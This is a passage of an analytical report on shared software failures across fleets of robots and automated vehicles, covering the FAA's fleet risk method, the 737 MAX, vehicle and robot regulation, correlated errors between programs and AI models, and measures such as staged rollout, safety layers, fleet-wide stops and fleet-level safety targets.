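The draft includes a worked example about an invented aircraft whose entertainment system can short-circuit. This has happened nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, so F is about 10⁻⁶. An average of 335 aircraft will fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, so about nine more short circuits are expected. Engineers estimate that one in nine short circuits burns through the system's case, one burn-through in 20 starts an uncontrollable fire, and nine in ten of those fires cause a crash. The expected number of crashes is then 0.044.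 If 68% of the 78 people on board die in a crash, the expected number of deaths is 2.3.

For aircraft carrying 150 people or more, the draft suggests considering corrective action above three expected deaths. For smaller aircraft, it leaves out the number on board and uses a guideline of 0.02, which is three deaths divided by 150 people. The entertainment system exceeds this guideline, at 0.044 × 0.68 = 0.03. But the risk to each person on board is only 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, far below the draft's individual-risk guideline of 10⁻⁷, so the defect is a concern only when the risk is added up across the whole fleet.

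The method does not give extra weight to large accidents. A defect in a 300-seat aircraft has the same allowance of three deaths as one in a 150-seat aircraft, so it may cause crashes only half as often. The guidelines are not strict limits, and a review board may consider other factors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA used this method after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. It had certified the plane in March 2017, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Every MAX had MCAS, a program that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor was off by 21 degrees, so MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The plane crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

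The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes another fault that most of the fleet shared. An alert should have warned pilots when the plane's two sensors gave different readings, but it worked only on planes with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing employees knew this, and the company kept delivering planes without telling airlines or the FAA. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety.

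The MCAS fault got past the principle that no single failure may be catastrophic because Boeing counted on pilots to step in. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects a response in four seconds. After the crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had identified a false reading from one sensor in its safety analysis but had used engineering judgement in deciding not to examine it. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rule, and the FAA found no violation either in a draft review in February 2019.

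Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. In December its engineers estimated that if Boeing left the software unchanged, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of a fleet of 4,800 planes. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee gives that life as 30 years, whereas Good Morning America reported about 45. The engineers had already accounted for the directive and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly.

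The forecast was nearly 1,000 times the three-death guideline in the later draft handbook. The FAA accepted that the software had to change, but let the planes fly in the meantime because it expected a fix by July 2019. When congressional staff asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether the agency had decided the changes could wait, he agreed that it had.

The House committee's description of the forecast as one crash every two years is an average for 4,800 planes, but airlines had only 387 by March 2019. If the risk was proportional to the number of planes, the forecast implied at most about a 1.7% chance of another crash in the five months after the first one (1.1% if the fleet's life was 45 years). On those figures, waiting a few months for a fix might look reasonable.

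It was still a large risk by the FAA's own standards. The same assumptions imply three to five expected deaths between December and July, and the draft handbook suggests a guideline of one when the aim is to prevent a second crash on a passenger flight. (The FAA was using the 2011 edition in 2018, so this comparison is only a rough indication.)

The greater weakness was the assumption that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If half had failed, the risk would have been 50 times as high, and the chance of another crash within five months about 57%. One test pilot's slow response was a good reason to doubt the assumption, though it did not prove that half would fail. Boeing has found no record of having told the FAA about the test. If the FAA had given a 90% chance to one in 100 pilots failing and a 10% chance to half failing, its forecast would have been about six times as high.

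On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and other officials told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS again played a key role. The FAA at first maintained that the MAX could keep flying while other countries grounded it. The FAA grounded the plane later that month, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports.

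A later review, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), found that FAA guidance did not explain how decision-makers should account for uncertainty in the method's results. The National Academies also learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. The FAA was right to ask about the whole fleet, but its answer depended heavily on one number that it had little evidence for. An estimate of how often a robot policy harms people could easily have the same weakness.

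### Recalls and limits on exempted vehicles

Aircraft makers need the FAA's approval before they sell a new design, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software in advance. The main federal safeguard against a shared fault is therefore a recall after someone discovers it. A recall can cover every car with a certain software version, as Waymo's have done. Once a manufacturer decides that its cars have a safety defect, it has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA, and it must repair the cars for free.

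The law does not specify how many failures amount to a defect. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a defect requires a significant number of failures, which can be a small share of the vehicles. In 2016 NHTSA advised makers of automated vehicles that a sufficiently severe hazard could count as a defect before it had hurt anyone. This approach suits a learned policy because every copy has the same flaws. But a recall does not by itself take cars off the road, and many stay in use until their owners or the manufacturer repair them.

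NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The forms it introduced in 2021 have a field for the software version, which would help investigators find crashes with a shared cause. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential, so outside researchers often cannot use it.

The United States limits how many vehicles a manufacturer can sell under some exemptions from federal safety standards. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption to sell cars without a steering wheel or other equipment that the standards assume a car has. The usual exemptions for new technology cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and last two years, so one exemption allows up to 5,000. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have raised the yearly cap in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. A draft House bill in January 2026 proposed a yearly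 cap of 90,000.

The cap on exempted cars limits how many people a shared fault in those cars could endanger, although it was not designed to do so. It applies to cars that lack certain equipment, however good their software is, and does not cover self-driving cars that have the equipment. Waymo could put the same driving system in thousands of cars because they still had steering wheels. Because the cap applies to each manufacturer separately, the number of cars sharing a fault could also exceed it if several manufacturers bought the same software from one supplier.

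### International, EU and British rules on automated driving

Several newer rules require approval before automated vehicles go on the road. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the text of a global regulation on automated driving. It requires manufacturers to document the case that their system is safe, submit to an audit of how they manage safety, and monitor vehicles in use. A problem found this way in one vehicle should lead them to check the others.

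Two older UN regulations deal more directly with the channels that connect a fleet. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, lists threats including an attack on vehicles through a manufacturer's servers and a loss of server services that affects how vehicles operate. The second threat resembles one possible explanation of the Wuhan stoppage. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to control their software updates, check whether an update affects safety, and ensure that a vehicle can recover if installation fails. It helps less when an update installs correctly but contains a bad driving policy.

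The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical safety target. Based on accident data for existing transport, it suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation could be an acceptable overall rate when such vehicles enter the market. That rate would allow four expected deaths a year in a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each operate for 4,000 hours a year. Fleet A and Fleet B, with 0.4 expected deaths a year each, would both pass easily. When the EU adopted the regulation, approvals covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of one type a year. Like the American cap, this limited the damage a shared fault could do, although it did not mention shared faults.

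Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It lets ministers suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. These inspectors might well notice that crashes in different towns have the same cause. But a fleet could meet the careful-driver standard on average and still be prone to bursts of failures.

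None of these rules appears to limit how many vehicles may fail together or how many people a single software fault may kill.

### Robot standards

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for robots and another for the workplaces that use them. Its 2025 edition has more detailed requirements for safety functions, such as limiting speed or stopping when a person approaches, and adds requirements for cybersecurity. The standard covers only industrial use, so robots in homes or hospitals need other standards.

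Robot makers commonly use ISO 13849 for the control systems behind safety functions. A typical requirement is that no single fault disables the function and that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a rate that matches the upper limit of safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508. ISO 13849 also has a checklist for common-mode failures. Designers score points for measures such as separating the wiring, protecting against heat and using two different technologies, and need 65 points out of 100 to pass. Using different technologies earns 20 points, so a design with two identical channels can still pass.

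This checklist covers the channels inside one robot's safety system. ISO 10218 does not appear to address faults shared by thousands of robots, or to set stricter requirements as more robots are sold. A reliable protective stop would prevent many injuries from a bad policy, even if every copy went wrong at once. But the stop may also run on the same firmware in every robot, and stopping helps only when a motionless robot is safe.

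Stopping is often unsafe for humanoids. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power may drop it on someone. This makes common-mode failure more serious, because a lost connection or shutdown command that would only strand a fleet of wheeled robots could make a fleet of humanoids fall over. An ISO committee has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, but its work has concentrated on the stability of the individual robot.

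An EU machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to covering a robot's learned policy. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. But a policy that only moves boxes may not count as a safety component, even though it controls where the robot's arm goes.

### What the fields measure, forbid and leave open

| Field | What it puts a number on | What it forbids | What it leaves to judgement |
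|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Random hardware failures, including those with shared causes | Omitting highly recommended methods without a reason | Whether good methods have made the software safe enough |
| US nuclear plants | The added risk if digital controls fail | A significant shared failure without adequate safeguards or a diverse backup | Whether the backup is different enough |
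| US civil aviation | Catastrophic failures per flight hour, and expected deaths from a known defect | A catastrophe from any single failure | How pilots will react, and when to ground a fleet |
| US road vehicles | The number of exempted vehicles | Leaving a known safety defect without a remedy | When a fault is serious enough for a recall |
| Industrial robots | Hardware failures in safety functions | In many safety functions, loss of the function from a single fault | The learned policy, and how many robots share it |

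NRC reviewers assume that all the identical channels fail together, but they examine only one plant. FAA engineers add up the risk across every owner's aircraft but count one crash at a time, which was reasonable for the MAX because each crash also required a false sensor reading on that particular plane.

Either method alone would probably miss Fleet B's shock. A reviewer who looked at one warehouse with 50 robots would usually find at most one death, even after assuming the shared policy fails. The FAA's formula would give 0.04 expected deaths a year, or 1.2 over a 30-year fleet life, below the guideline of three. A regulator who combined the two methods would assume that all 10,000 robots fail on the same afternoon and ask the developer how many people they could reach before something other than the policy stopped them.

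## Measures that limit how far a shared failure spreads

The death toll of a common shock depends on how many robots it reaches, how dangerous each one becomes and how long the danger lasts. Suppose that during Fleet B's shock, each robot has a 0.1% chance per hour of killing someone, and the shock lasts four hours. The expected toll is then

10,000 robots × 0.001 deaths per robot-hour × 4 hours = 40 deaths.

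Halving any of these numbers halves the toll, and a developer may also be able to make shocks rarer. Most of the available measures are already known in software engineering and machine safety, but most of the evidence about them comes from ordinary programs rather than learned policies.

### Software from separate teams

If several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote among the programs should nearly always be right. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

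Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

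Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, as calculated from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

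A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why this should happen. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x, and let p be its average over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ.

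Separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In that case, if programs fail on 1% of inputs on average, two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. Suppose instead that 2% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5% of inputs, or 1 in 200. Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority of three programs gets it wrong about 65% of the time.

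AI coding agents, which write software from written instructions, have made it cheap to produce separate versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 69 combinations of agent, AI model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance cases, and 27 of those never failed in the million cases that followed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

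Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting did little to prevent failures from the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, but the worst groups failed 419 times, almost as often as a typical program with the mistake.

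*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used 224 programming problems and 12 AI models. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and five programs did hardly better. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Giving the same model different instructions made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem permits. This is a problem for robots, because developers would want voting mainly for rare and difficult scenes.

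### Correlated errors between AI models

A learned policy gets its behaviour from training, so trained models are a closer comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. A robot maker that picked the two best policies on the market might therefore get less diversity than it expected.

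Later results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, though that range comes from other research. Surprising events can also produce correlated errors, because they make any sensible forecaster wrong.

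For robots, it also matters whether two policies that fail in the same scene do the same thing, since one may freeze while the other accelerates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. A developer could calculate something similar for two robot policies by running them through the same recorded scenes.

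Published comparisons of robot policies are less informative. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes four failure patterns that recur across policies, including letting go of an object too early or too late and drifting from the intended path. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) finds that every policy often failed to carry out movements, for instance because of an unstable grip, while failures to understand the scene varied more between policies. That variation is mildly encouraging, because a blind spot is often a failure to understand a scene. But both papers compare kinds of failure and don't show whether policies fail in the same situations. Two policies that each drop one cup in ten may drop the same cups or different ones, and only dropping the same cups would produce a common shock.

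### Several policies in one fleet

A developer can use diversity within each robot or between robots. Within a robot, two different policies run side by side, and the robot takes a safe action if they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention two early systems of this kind. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if the results differed too much, because the crew could fly and land without them. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their two programs disagreed. The danger in such systems is that both programs make the same mistake.

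Comparing two learned policies is harder. One may steer left around a box and the other right, and both may be safe, so a robot that stopped at every disagreement would rarely finish its work. Averaging the two paths would steer the robot into the box. The robot could instead check whether either policy predicts a collision with a person. This would make shocks rarer to the extent that the two policies fail in different situations.

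A company could run one policy on half of its fleet and an unrelated policy on the other half. If each policy has a shock once in 1,000 years, shocks would happen twice as often but each would kill 20 people instead of 40, so expected deaths would not change. They might rise, because each policy would learn from fewer robots. In Fleet B, single-death accidents kill an average of 0.36 people a year and shocks kill 0.04. If less training data made single-death accidents 11% more common, the extra deaths would roughly equal those from shocks. Splitting a fleet limits each shock to half the robots and keeps the rest working for a hospital or warehouse that depends on them, but it is a poor way to reduce expected deaths.

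### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company installs a new version on a few robots, waits, and then installs it on more. Suppose a new version has a flaw that harms someone once per 100,000 robot-hours, and the company takes 72 hours to notice and withdraw it. With 10,000 robots running round the clock, the flaw causes

10,000 × 72 ÷ 100,000 = 7.2 harms.

With 100 robots, the flaw causes an expected 0.07 harms. But a small trial may not reveal the flaw at all. In a one-week trial, 100 robots work 16,800 hours, so the expected number of harms is 0.168, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.168), or about 15%. About 85% of versions with this flaw would pass the trial.

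| Robots in the trial | Expected harms in a week | Chance that a week reveals the flaw | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 15% | 125 days |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 81% | 12.5 days |
| 10,000 | 17 | nearly 100% | 30 hours |

The first harm comes after 100,000 robot-hours on average, however many robots share those hours. A trial therefore does little to prevent the first harm from such a flaw, but it prevents those that would follow while the company works out what is wrong.

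Companies can learn faster if they track near misses, such as a robot arm passing too close to someone's head, instead of waiting for injuries. If the robots record 30 near misses for each harm (an invented ratio), 100 robots would record about five near misses in a week, and the chance of seeing at least one is over 99%. This works only if someone has decided in advance what counts as a near miss and how many are too many.

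No trial of realistic length would prove statistically that a version is safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a cycle in which only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is a reason not to begin such use. It proposes that developers also rely on sound engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method by Bishop and colleagues that breaks the cycle into smaller steps. At each stage, the developer cautiously estimates the chance of operating for a limited future period without a failure. Exposure stays low at first, and evidence from safe operation then improves the estimate.

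Safe driving by an old version counts only partly as evidence for a new one. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), one version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 80% confident that the next version is safer. A cautious assessor still needs significantly more driving before she can make the same claim about the new version, because believing it is probably better than the old one is a weaker starting point than direct confidence that the design meets its goal.

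Some flaws will not appear in a small trial however long it lasts. A hundred robots would not have overloaded the remote staff as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout, and a trial in July will not reveal a problem with snow. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend gradually increasing exposure for groups of AI agents, along with simulations and deliberate attempts to make the agents fail. A robot developer could use simulation to send 10,000 requests to its servers at once without risking anyone's safety.

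Staging also delays repairs. If a new version fixes a dangerous fault, the robots updated last keep that fault longer, so a company may reasonably shorten the trial for an urgent fix.

Staging reduces the number of robots reached by a flaw that a trial reveals, so shocks across the whole fleet become rarer. If Fleet B's shock always came from faulty updates and trials caught 80% of those updates, the 40-death accident would occur once in 5,000 years, just inside the extended British limit of once in 4,000 years. Staging does not reduce the risk from a blind spot that every robot already has.

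### Safety layers outside the policy

A safety layer is a separate controller that can overrule the policy. The simplest kind enforces a fixed limit on speed or force, whatever the policy commands. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in robots that use large AI models, describes a control module that turns the policy's chosen action into motor commands the robot's joints can carry out. A developer could put these limits in that module or just below it. The module normally just keeps movements physically possible, which would not prevent the robot from hitting someone.

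Simple limits are useful because developers can calculate what they guarantee. An arm's kinetic energy is half its moving mass times the square of its speed. An arm with 10 kg of moving mass has 20 joules at 2 metres per second, but about 0.3 joules, or one sixty-fourth as much, at 0.25 metres per second. If a limit of 0.25 metres per second works, no flaw in the policy can make that arm hit anyone with more than about 0.3 joules, even if all 10,000 copies go wrong together.

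However, a robot holding a knife can still injure someone at low speed, and a force limit does not stop a robot from dropping a patient, handing over the wrong medicine or failing to act when someone needs help. An arm limited to an eighth of its former speed also gets less done, so companies will want to lift the limit when nobody is nearby. The robot then needs a reliable way to detect people.

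At that point the safety layer may share the policy's blind spots. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a design with three parts: a doer that chooses actions, a checker that can block them, and a fallback that takes over. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to a pair of this kind. His subject is software security, but the mathematics also fits a robot. Let b be the chance that the policy commands a dangerous movement in a given scene, and t the chance that the checker would miss it. Then

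chance that a dangerous movement gets through = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive if the policy and the checker tend to fail in the same scenes. Suppose the policy commands a dangerous movement in 1 scene out of 1,000 and the checker misses 1 in 100. If they fail independently, a dangerous movement gets past the checker in 1 scene out of 100,000. But if the policy's dangerous commands all come in a few murky scenes where the checker misses half of them, one gets past in 1 scene out of 2,000. The checker would still appear 99% reliable in a test with ordinary scenes.

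Ghanem argues that a learned checker tends to share the blind spots of a learned system, while fixed rules avoid this problem for the faults they cover. A checker that finds people with the policy's own cameras and vision model would miss anyone the vision model misses. A laser scanner that stops the arm when anything enters a marked zone does not have to recognise a person, but it could still miss a hand below its beam. Developers can estimate the overlap by testing the checker on both artificial dangerous commands and ones the policy has produced. If the checker misses many more of the policy's commands, its failures are not independent of the policy's.

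A safety layer can also fail in many robots at once, and its average success rate doesn't show this risk. Suppose a layer prevents, on average, 90% of the deaths in Fleet B's shock. If it fails independently in one robot out of ten, each shock kills about four people, once in 1,000 years. If every robot runs the same firmware and the layer fails in all of them in one shock out of ten, 40 people die once in 10,000 years. Expected deaths are the same in both cases, but the shared weakness only makes the 40-death accident rarer, whereas independent failures make the largest accident smaller by limiting how many robots can hurt someone during a shock.

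### Stopping the whole fleet

A fleet-wide stop is a command that shortens a shock by halting every robot with a certain version. In the four-hour case of Fleet B's shock, ten people die per hour on average. If the developer stops the robots after half an hour, about five people die instead of 40. If it takes three hours, about 30 die. If all the deaths happen in the first minute, a stop cannot prevent them.

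Most of the delay may come before anyone gives the command. On average, the second death would come 12 minutes into the shock, perhaps in a different town from the first, and someone would have to realize that the two were related. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), a set of slides by two engineers at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, recommends detecting problems faster, linking related alerts and contacting staff automatically. It ranks quick recovery above preventing failures. That priority makes sense for keeping a warehouse running, but recovering quickly does not undo injuries that have already happened.

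Bogle and Corpuz also point out that robots often have intermittent network connections, and that movement makes this worse. An offline robot will not receive a stop command. Developers could design robots to stop whenever they lose contact, but then an ordinary network fault would halt the fleet, which may be what happened in Wuhan. An intruder who gained control of the stop command could also halt the fleet deliberately.

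Stopping a whole fleet can itself hurt people, for example if a car halts in a fast lane or a robot drops the patient it is lifting. Suppose that at any moment, 200 of the 10,000 robots are doing tasks where a sudden stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Every fleet-wide stop then causes 0.02 expected deaths. Fleet B's shock causes 0.04 expected deaths a year. With more than two false alarms a year, the stop command would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it prevented every death from the shock.

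Developers should still include a stop command, but with several levels. A mild command could tell robots to finish what they are doing and accept no new work. A stronger one could tell each robot to reach a safe position before stopping, by pulling over, setting down its load or lowering the patient. An immediate halt would be for cases where moving any further is more dangerous than stopping. The safe position depends on the task, so each robot has to work it out locally, preferably with something other than the policy that has just failed. Eckhardt and Lee assumed in their model that a critical system has no safe state to fall back on. This may be true of some robots, and a stop command would then offer little protection. Where a safe state exists, the command shortens a shock but does not reduce how often shocks occur or how many robots they reach at first.

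### Rollback

A rollback returns robots to the version they ran before an update, so they can go back to work, while a stop leaves their owners without them. In the staged-rollout example, 10,000 robots cause an expected 7.2 harms if the company takes 72 hours to withdraw the flawed version. If the company noticed the problem and rolled back within two hours, they would cause 0.2.

This speed is realistic only if each robot keeps the old version in storage and can switch to it safely. Otherwise the company has to resend the old version, and Waymo's recalls suggest that new driving software can take weeks to reach every car. A robot should also not change its policy in the middle of a task, so some robots will switch later than others.

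The old version may no longer work with the rest of the robot. The Agility slides list software, configurations, models, calibrations and security credentials among the things a company delivers over the air. If the company restores last month's policy but keeps this month's camera calibration, the combination may be untested. Bogle and Corpuz favour declarative updates, in which engineers describe the state each robot should be in, and the software brings the robot to that state and keeps it there. This helps a company restore a complete, matching set, but the system will also copy any mistake in the description to every robot.

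A rollback also brings back any fault that the update had repaired, so the company has to choose between two dangers, one of them new and poorly understood. Rollback can shorten a shock that comes from a recent change, but it does not help if the flaw is older than the stored version. If a fleet's software has never recognised backwards-facing pickups, for example, returning to last month's version will not fix the problem.

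### Limits on robots per version or region

A company or regulator could limit how many robots run one version. Suppose Fleet B's robots used five unrelated versions, with 2,000 robots each, and each version had a shock once in 1,000 years. The fleet would then have a shock every 200 years on average, and each would kill eight people instead of 40. This would not help on the extended British line, because the limit for eight deaths is once in 800 years and the fleet would still exceed it by a factor of four. The former Dutch line would no longer apply, because it started at ten deaths. A limit per version therefore matters much more to someone with a strong aversion to large accidents.

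If the five versions were successive releases that shared a vision model, the limit would help only with faults that one release had introduced. A company could easily get some of that protection by keeping a fifth of its robots on the previous release for a month. Those robots would avoid any new fault, and engineers could compare the two releases, but the robots would also wait a month longer for any repairs in the new one.

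A limit per region addresses causes outside the policy, such as a blackout, a storm or the loss of a local network. It also makes a stoppage easier to clear. If a recovery crew needs half an hour to move a stranded robot, ten crews can clear 40 robots in two hours, but would need more than two days of continuous work to clear 1,000. Unlike a limit per version, a regional limit does not contain a faulty update sent to every city on the same afternoon. Both limits reduce how many robots a shock reaches, but a company needs to know which causes it is guarding against to choose between them.

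## Ways to write a target for a whole fleet

A regulator could write a safety target for a robot fleet in at least five ways. It could limit the average rate of deaths, add a margin to that limit, set a separate budget for common-mode failures, apply a criterion line to each software version, or cap the number of robots and raise the cap as evidence accumulates. The table applies an example of each to Fleets A and B. The limits are illustrative, although 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour is roughly the rate at which Americans die at work.

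| Form of target | Example | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate alone | 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per robot-hour, or 0.8 a year | Passes | Passes |
| Rate with a margin of ten | 0.08 deaths a year | Fails | Fails |
| Common-mode budget | 0.02 expected deaths a year from shared causes | Passes | Fails |
| Line for each version | F = 0.01/N for ten or more deaths | Passes | Fails |
| Rising cap | 10,000 robots only after three years without a death | 87% chance of reaching 10,000 | 88% chance of reaching 10,000 |

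### A rate target alone

If every death is equally bad, a regulator has good reason to limit only the total. A rate is also easy to compare with the rate for the people or machines that the robots replace, and developers can check most of it against their accident records. Fleets A and B are both at half the example limit, so both pass.

One way to choose the target is to start from human performance. *Risk Management Core* (2023) estimates that a hypothetical Berlin fleet of 1,000 driverless vans would kill one person a year at pedestrian crossings, or about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and uses accident data for human drivers to decide what rate is acceptable.

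Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, looked at the risks people accept in other fields, using figures that mostly date from debates over nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They put the acceptable yearly risk of death at about 1 in 100,000 at work and 1 in a million for risks that people do not choose. They divided these figures by four because death rates have fallen since those debates. This gives a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year on the new risk of death that automated cars may pose to a passer-by.

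That risk grows with the number of automated cars, so each car has to become safer as more are added. In the calculation for German motorways, the limit for passers-by becomes stricter than the limit for the cars' own users once about 3% of cars are automated. For Fleets A and B, the same limit would require the risk from their 0.4 deaths a year to be spread evenly over at least 1.6 million people. Junietz and colleagues mention systematic software failures as a possible new danger, but a limit on each person's risk is the same whether those failures kill people one at a time or together.

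A limit on average deaths per year can still allow a large common shock. Fleet B would still meet the limit of 0.8 deaths a year if its shock came once in 91 years instead of once in 1,000. Over 30 years, it would then have about a 28% chance of an accident that kills 40 people.

### A margin for unknown flaws

A regulator could require a fleet's estimated death rate to be well below the acceptable one, because all the copies share any flaw that testing missed. How large the margin should be depends on how likely such a flaw is and how bad it would be. If a policy has a probability q of a flaw that makes it m times as deadly, the expected rate is the flawless rate multiplied by

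1 − q + q × m.

With a 1% chance of a flaw that makes the robots 100 times as deadly, this factor is about 2. If the flaw makes them 1,000 times as deadly, the factor is about 11. A margin of ten would more than cover the milder flaw but not quite the worse one.

People may want a large margin for other reasons. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a survey by Liu and colleagues which found that people might tolerate automated cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only a hundredfold improvement. The survey measures what people want, so it does not help engineers estimate q or m.

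No margin can distinguish Fleet A from Fleet B, because their expected deaths are equal. A margin of ten reduces the allowance to 0.08 deaths a year, and both fleets exceed it by a factor of five. Accident records for Fleet B would probably contain only its single deaths, so a regulator who relied on them and set a limit between 0.36 and 0.4 deaths a year would even pass Fleet B and fail Fleet A.

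A margin also gives a company little reason to work on the shock in particular. Fleet B could meet the limit of 0.08 by cutting its single deaths from 0.36 a year to 0.04. This would save many more lives than eliminating the shock, but a 40-death accident would be as likely as before.

Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?*, a 2025 proposal for driver-assistance systems, ties the limit to the size of the fleet. If 100,000 cars each use such a system for 1,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour gives 0.1 expected deaths, or about a 10% chance of at least one. The proposal would require critical events to be so unlikely that nobody should expect one during the product's lifetime. To apply it, engineers count violations of safety requirements and give less weight to the less critical ones. Fleets A and B would both fail by a wide margin, since each would cause about four deaths in ten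 years.

### A separate budget for common-mode failure

Operating records provide less evidence about common shocks than about single accidents, so a regulator might want to set a stricter target for the shocks alone. A separate budget for them would also require the developer to list the causes of failure its robots share and estimate how many deaths each could lead to.

If the regulator sets the budget for shared causes as a percentage of expected deaths, a fleet can meet it by causing more single deaths. Suppose the budget is 5%. Fleet A passes because it has no shared causes, and Fleet B fails because its share is 10%. But Fleet B would pass if its single deaths rose from 0.36 to 0.76 a year, because the shock's 0.04 would then be only 5% of the total. An absolute budget avoids this problem. With a budget of 0.02 deaths a year from shared causes, the company would have to halve either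 the frequency of the shock or its death toll.

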